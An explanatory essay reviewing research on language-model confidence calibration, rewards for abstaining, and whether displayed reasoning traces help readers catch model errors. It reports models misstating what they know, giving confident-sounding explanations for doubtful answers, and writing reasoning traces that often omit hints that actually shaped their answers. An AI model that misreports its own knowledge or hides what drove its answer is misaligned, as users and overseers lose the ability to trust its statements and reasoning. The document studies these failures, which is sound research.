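Models can also deny knowing an answer that they can give. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", the model replied that it didn't. On another question, it replied that it didn't know when asked directly but made up a detailed answer to the "Do you know" version. Further training made its replies to the two versions agree. These examples show that a model can both understate and overstate what it knows, but they don't show how often such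 contradictions occur.

Orgad and colleagues found signals of truthfulness inside models that could reveal errors not apparent from the output, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). A developer could read these signals with a separate program or train the model to express them.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the second approach. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

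$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is the usual outcome reward. The second subtracts the square of the gap between the stated confidence and what happened, a penalty that forecasters call the Brier score. The table shows a model's expected reward on a question it has a 60% chance of getting right.

| Stated confidence *q* | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
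| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Claiming certainty earns slightly more when the answer is right, but loses much more when it is wrong. The best choice is the honest one, and this holds for any probability. If *p* is the chance of being right, the average reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

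The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so any other figure lowers the model's average score. When *q* equals *p*, that average is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The squared penalty would not work alone, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. With the outcome reward added, this trick earns 0, which is less than the *p*² a model can earn by trying. If we replaced the square with a logarithmic penalty, which forecasters also use, our model would average about −0.07 by answering honestly, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

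The reward is also higher for a model whose confidence differs correctly between easy and hard questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 60% of the time overall, and its average reward is 0.36. If it states 90% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, its average reward is 0.45.

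This scheme is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to combine such penalties over many thresholds into confidence rewards that give models no incentive to misstate their confidence. Weighting each threshold *t* by 2(1 − *t*) gives exactly the reward in the table. A model trained on this reward is in effect taking the penalised test at every threshold at once, with lower thresholds counting for more.

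### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, in two separate experiments. One used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of these questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on the kind of task it was trained on and on several others, including trivia and science questions. A calibration error of 0.37 means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

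| Practice and reward | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
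| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, the confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error for HotpotQA and greatly reduced it for mathematics, with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of this benefit carried over to unfamiliar tasks, while rewarding correctness alone made calibration on those tasks worse than before training. But an error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%.

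The comparison with the ordinary reward somewhat favours the new method, because the model trained only on correctness had not been trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline was a separate program trained to predict when that model would be right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar tasks, close to the new method's 0.03 and 0.21. The main advantage of the confidence reward may be that one model can both answer questions and estimate its confidence.

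Rewarding a model for honesty helped more than having it write about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained to state its confidence honestly to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. This counts against the idea that models mainly need to see more written examples of doubt.

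In the mathematics experiment, the researchers also tried giving the model such examples before it practised, using analyses of uncertainty that DeepSeek-R1 had written for solutions to 500 problems. This version had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, lower than before any training. The researchers suspect that imitating the examples made the model forget some of what it had learned.

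### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can also reward a model for declining to answer, without asking it for a number. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Like DeepSeek, it compared each attempt's score with the average for a group of the model's attempts at the same question. When wrong answers outnumber right ones, the average is negative, so an abstention scores above it and training makes abstaining more likely. The opposite happens when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The model therefore learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%.

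They trained models on questions from one collection and tested them on four, with and without documents from a search system. The documents were not always useful. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, including a version whose training counted abstentions as wrong answers.

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
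| No | Abstaining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| No | Abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Yes | Abstaining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Yes | Abstaining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

Changing the score for abstaining from −1 to 0 removed more than half of the wrong answers. When training scored abstentions as errors, the model stopped abstaining. It then made more errors than before training when it had no documents, but fewer when it had them, because it had learned to use them better. A model with access to a search system therefore still needed a reward that permits abstention.

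The model abstained selectively. It declined to answer 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost none of the methods answered correctly, but only 2.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which were unlike anything in this training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

A model that learned to abstain by imitation did much worse. The researchers found training questions that a model never answered correctly in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it to respond "I don't know" to them. The model had been able to solve most of the GSM8K problems before the fine-tuning, but it then abstained on 91.3% of them, which shows that it had not learned when abstaining was appropriate.

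The best score for abstaining depends on how much an error matters. When Wei and colleagues raised it to 0.5, the model's abstentions on one set of questions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%. They considered this too cautious. But they judged the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A score of 0.5 for abstaining raises that threshold to 75%. The more cautious model might be better in a hospital.

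If the threshold is fixed during training, a developer who wants thresholds of both 50% and 75% has to train two models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes training one model to follow whatever confidence target it receives. It reports that this largely preserves the model's other abilities and achieves competitive calibration. Moon found that existing models hardly responded to the stated threshold, a weakness this training addresses.

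### Are reasoning models overconfident?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, even though reasoning training usually rewards only correctness. The study compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with their ordinary versions on six sets of questions. Each model had to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

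A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary model without being more accurate. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning model built from the same base were both right about 72% of the time. The ordinary model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers. The reasoning model used a wider range, and its calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary model.

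To see where the improvement came from, Yoon and colleagues interrupted models at different points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as they went on, while the ordinary models' showed no consistent improvement. The researchers then edited the traces of one reasoning model. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised its calibration error on the trivia questions from 0.04 to 0.11. Removing its detours, in which it considered other answers or went back over a step, raised the error to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning.

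An ordinary model could gain some of the same benefit if its instructions included three examples of this kind of reasoning. These examples reduced the error of one model, GLM-4-32B, from 0.15 to 0.03 on the trivia questions. Forcing a reasoning model to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably help. Considering alternatives seems to matter more than reasoning for longer.

Other studies have found that reasoning models are overconfident. Damani and colleagues cite Mei and colleagues, who found that deeper reasoning could make this overconfidence worse, although asking the models to examine their own reasoning sometimes helped. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, training for correctness alone worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks.

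These findings can be reconciled, because a model can be less overconfident than its predecessor and still be overconfident. The reasoning model in the trivia example rarely gave a confidence below 55%. On a harder set of questions, it was right only 49% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.20.

The studies also made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues used ordinary models that had already been trained to follow instructions, which can itself harm calibration, whereas Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained model. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness was also much smaller, and its responses on HotpotQA averaged 92 tokens, which left little room to consider alternatives. Reasoning may therefore improve stated confidence when the model actually compares possible answers, but rewarding correctness alone does not ensure that it will.

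A model may also state a suitable confidence when asked but not otherwise. Yoon and colleagues had to prompt three of the six reasoning models to assess their confidence, because those models rarely did so even when the instructions required it. The study's questions all had answers, so good results on them don't contradict the failures Kirichenko and colleagues found on questions without answers.

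### Accuracy, usefulness and the cost of caution

A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong. The model trained for confidence on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 but got 38% of the familiar questions wrong. Its confidence also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time. A reader who sees "60%" knows the answer may be wrong but still has to find the right one some other way.

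Unfamiliar subjects are a more serious problem. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained to judge their confidence on trivia did so unreliably on other subjects, and the newer reward helped but did not solve the problem. A model's confidence figures may be trustworthy for mathematics but misleading for law, and a user cannot easily tell which subjects it was trained on. Most of the evidence also comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size, but they did not test models as large as current commercial systems.

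Users may also dislike cautious answers, but neither Damani and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested this. When Llama-3.1-8B had documents to consult, the version that could abstain without penalty gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the version that always answered. That trade is worthwhile for users who think a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

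But people can make that choice sensibly only if they recognise the errors. A user who does not notice the extra 29 wrong answers will mainly see that one chatbot declines more than a third of the questions and the other answers them all. Having the model state its confidence could make caution less frustrating, because it would still offer its best guess. The developer of a medical service could then hide answers with less than 90% confidence, while a quiz player could see every answer with its percentage.

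## Does showing the reasoning help readers catch mistakes?

Few chatbots give a percentage for how confident they are in an answer, so readers mostly have to judge it by its text. If a chatbot shows its reasoning, readers could in principle check the steps and find any errors. In experiments, explanations and reasoning traces have often made people more willing to accept a model's answers, but have not reliably helped them reject wrong ones.

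### Why fluent text is persuasive

Judging speakers' knowledge by their fluency and confidence works less well with chatbots than with people. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* gives the example of a doctor who has never met a patient but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis typically sounds. This doctor's explanations might be just as comforting as an experienced doctor's.

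Ease of reading can also make a statement seem truer. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would if guessing, and the easy ones more often. A year later, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found a similar effect with rhyme. People thought "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" described human behaviour more accurately than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The difference shrank when the researchers warned people to separate a saying's style from its meaning.

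Length can have the same effect. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students who had little at stake found a proposal more persuasive when it came with more arguments, even weak ones. Students the proposal would affect paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. A chatbot can produce a long, readable argument for almost any answer, so length and readability are little help to a hurried reader judging whether the answer is right.

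### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' accuracy and with the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw.

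In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how accurate the models were. With GPT-3.5, people's confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging it. Steyvers calls the mismatch between what models know and what people think the models know a "calibration gap" in UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

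The choice of questions probably widened this gap. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. But people were also poor at telling which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time.

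In the second experiment, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt, as they should. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate on random pairs was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and stated confidence.

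Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where it did, such as those where a model with low internal confidence had written "I am not sure". For these answers, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its internal confidence. Such a chatbot might have a larger effect, because users could learn over time that its warnings were reliable.

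The matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to choose a better one. Outside an experiment, a person with the same warning could look the answer up.

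The researchers suggest two reasons why a model with low internal confidence still writes a confident-sounding explanation. One is training on human feedback, which can also make errors harder to detect. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. The models in this study chose their answers before explaining them. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it might reflect the model's uncertainty more accurately.

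### User studies of displayed reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning trace helps people judge its answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered difficult science and math problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers divided the 125 participants equally among five groups.

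| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not an answer is correct. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, but about the same share of wrong ones. They judged the answers more accurately overall but were no better at catching mistakes. The conclusion better fits the results for one-sided arguments, where acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose.

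Readers who saw arguments on both sides were best protected against wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-percentage-point difference between these readers and the group that saw nothing could easily be due to chance.

The participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the traces only 56.5% of the time, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. A confusing trace seems to have been a useful warning. With summaries, people judged about equally well whether or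 not they found them helpful, which suggests that summaries may remove this warning. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of raw traces.

A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, also found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

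Readers notice some errors more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's moral judgment and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had planted errors in some of the explanations. People reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the correct reports probably came from guessing or general suspicion.

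Missing steps were also the most common fault in the ordinary reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but they can notice a missing consideration only by thinking of it themselves. Models given the same task missed omissions too.

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, lowering the odds by about 39%. That would reduce a detection rate of 50% to about 38%. People's agreement with the judgment and their stated trust in the model hardly changed, so asking users how much they trust a chatbot would not have revealed the problem.

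Park and colleagues also found that people who trusted the model more detected fewer errors. They suggest that people who agree with a judgment don't examine the reasoning closely. However, people who spot an error should trust the model less, which would produce the same pattern. The study had no group that saw the judgment without the reasoning, so it can't show whether seeing the reasoning helped.

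### Whether a trace reveals what influenced the answer

Even a careful reader can only examine what the trace contains. A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a user mentions that a colleague favours option C, and the model chooses C because of this remark. If the trace contains only a technical argument for C, the reader may take it as independent support for the colleague's view.

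In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by inserting hints into questions and checking whether the model's trace acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged these hints 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). James Chua and Owain Evans ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) and found a rate of 59% for R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

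*Lie to Me* repeated the test and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for R1. It attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the test, but all three studies found that R1 often failed to mention something that had influenced it. The tests only check whether a model mentions a planted hint. A model that does so could still leave out other influences, and most ordinary questions don't contain such a hint.

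Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training makes traces more faithful. Chua and Evans suspect that it does, because checking answers by rule doesn't reward traces that please a judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which training with outcome rewards made traces more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning can make traces less faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training encourages faithful traces.

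People may also misread how the parts of a trace are connected. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from traces and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the one they had removed. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to choose the influential sentence from four options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than 48%, and taking longer did not help.

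In one example, a model works out how far James runs in a week. The remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" affected its statement "Each sprint is 60 meters," but the earlier sentence giving the distance did not. Without the remark, the model began by considering what to find first. Apparent filler can therefore change what a model writes next, though here it may only have changed the order of the work. The models solved all of these easy problems, and the test doesn't show that people would miss a wrong number in the trace.

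### Steps with little effect on the answer

A reader may also spend time checking steps that had almost no influence. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the influence of each step by slightly changing the numbers in it. They stopped the model after the step and asked for the final answer. Let *P*₁ be the probability the model gave to its original answer with the step intact, and *P*₀ the probability with the step altered. They repeated the test after also altering all the earlier steps, which gives *Q*₁ and *Q*₀. The step's score is

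$$\text{TTS} = \frac{|P_1-P_0| + |Q_1-Q_0|}{2}$$

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. For example, a step scores 0.004 if altering it lowers the probability from 0.900 to 0.896 in the first test and from 0.300 to 0.296 in the second. The second test matters because a step may look unimportant only when earlier steps contain the same information.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left most of Nemotron's accuracy intact, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

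Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model gave the wrong answer despite the check. So readers can't assume that a model has used a check, even when the check is correct.

The study covers openly available models and mainly mathematics. Its method may also underestimate how much some steps contribute. Asking for the answer immediately after a step could miss effects that only appear later, and changing numbers is a poor test of a step that chooses a strategy in words.

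In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, usually in a single step, and that the remaining reasoning doesn't change the answer's probability. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. Wrong answers can also appear very late. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the most influential step in an ordinary model's incorrect response was often the one that stated the final answer. The model seemed to invent the answer at the end instead of working towards it, so a reader who checked only the earlier steps could miss the mistake.

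However, the steps a model writes may be unnecessary only because the problem is easy for it. If it can find the answer without writing anything down, changing the written steps won't affect the answer much. But when a calculation is too long for that, the model relies on the partial results in its text, and a wrong one can change the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed high-scoring steps, which supports this, although they didn't test whether the model could have solved those problems without any steps.

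Even on harder problems, some steps may not matter. On problems from the AIME contest, only 6.4% of one small reasoning model's steps scored above 0.3 for importance. A calculation can depend on a few steps, but a reader can't tell which ones by reading. Even tokens the model needs may tell the reader nothing about its reasoning, as the experiment with rows of dots showed.

A trace can also be useful without being faithful. A reader with the skill and time can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, because if every step is valid, the conclusion is true. But to check a remembered fact, such as a birthday, the reader needs a source.

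### Should models reason like their users?

Two position papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) recommend different responses. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* argues that AI systems used in important decisions should reason similarly to their users and report that reasoning faithfully. A doctor could then see where the reasoning behind a recommendation departed from medical practice. The paper reviews evidence that similar reasoning makes systems easier to understand and more trustworthy. It also reports a survey in which many users considered this similarity "essential" when they cared about the reasons for a decision.

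In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should call the text a model produces before its answer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces" instead of "thoughts" or "reasoning". They say the usual names reflect a wish that models reasoned like people, with little evidence that they do. They also say these names give users false confidence and lead researchers to spend time making the traces readable. In their view, developers should train the intermediate text for whatever improves accuracy and build a separate system to explain answers to users.

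Kambhampati and colleagues also treat OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw traces as an admission that people can't interpret them. But OpenAI could have had other reasons, such as preventing competitors from training models on the traces.

Both papers imply that an unfaithful trace should not be presented as an account of how the model reached its answer. They differ on whether to make the reasoning itself more human or to separate the explanation from it. The user study by Palod and colleagues suggests a problem for each proposal. Separate explanations that only defended the answer did not protect readers. A system that reasons like its user may also make the same mistakes as the user, who would then find them harder to notice.

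The argument for changing the vocabulary is also incomplete without a test of how the new terms affect readers. Researchers could show two groups the same traces, labelled "thoughts" for one and "intermediate tokens" for the other, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts.
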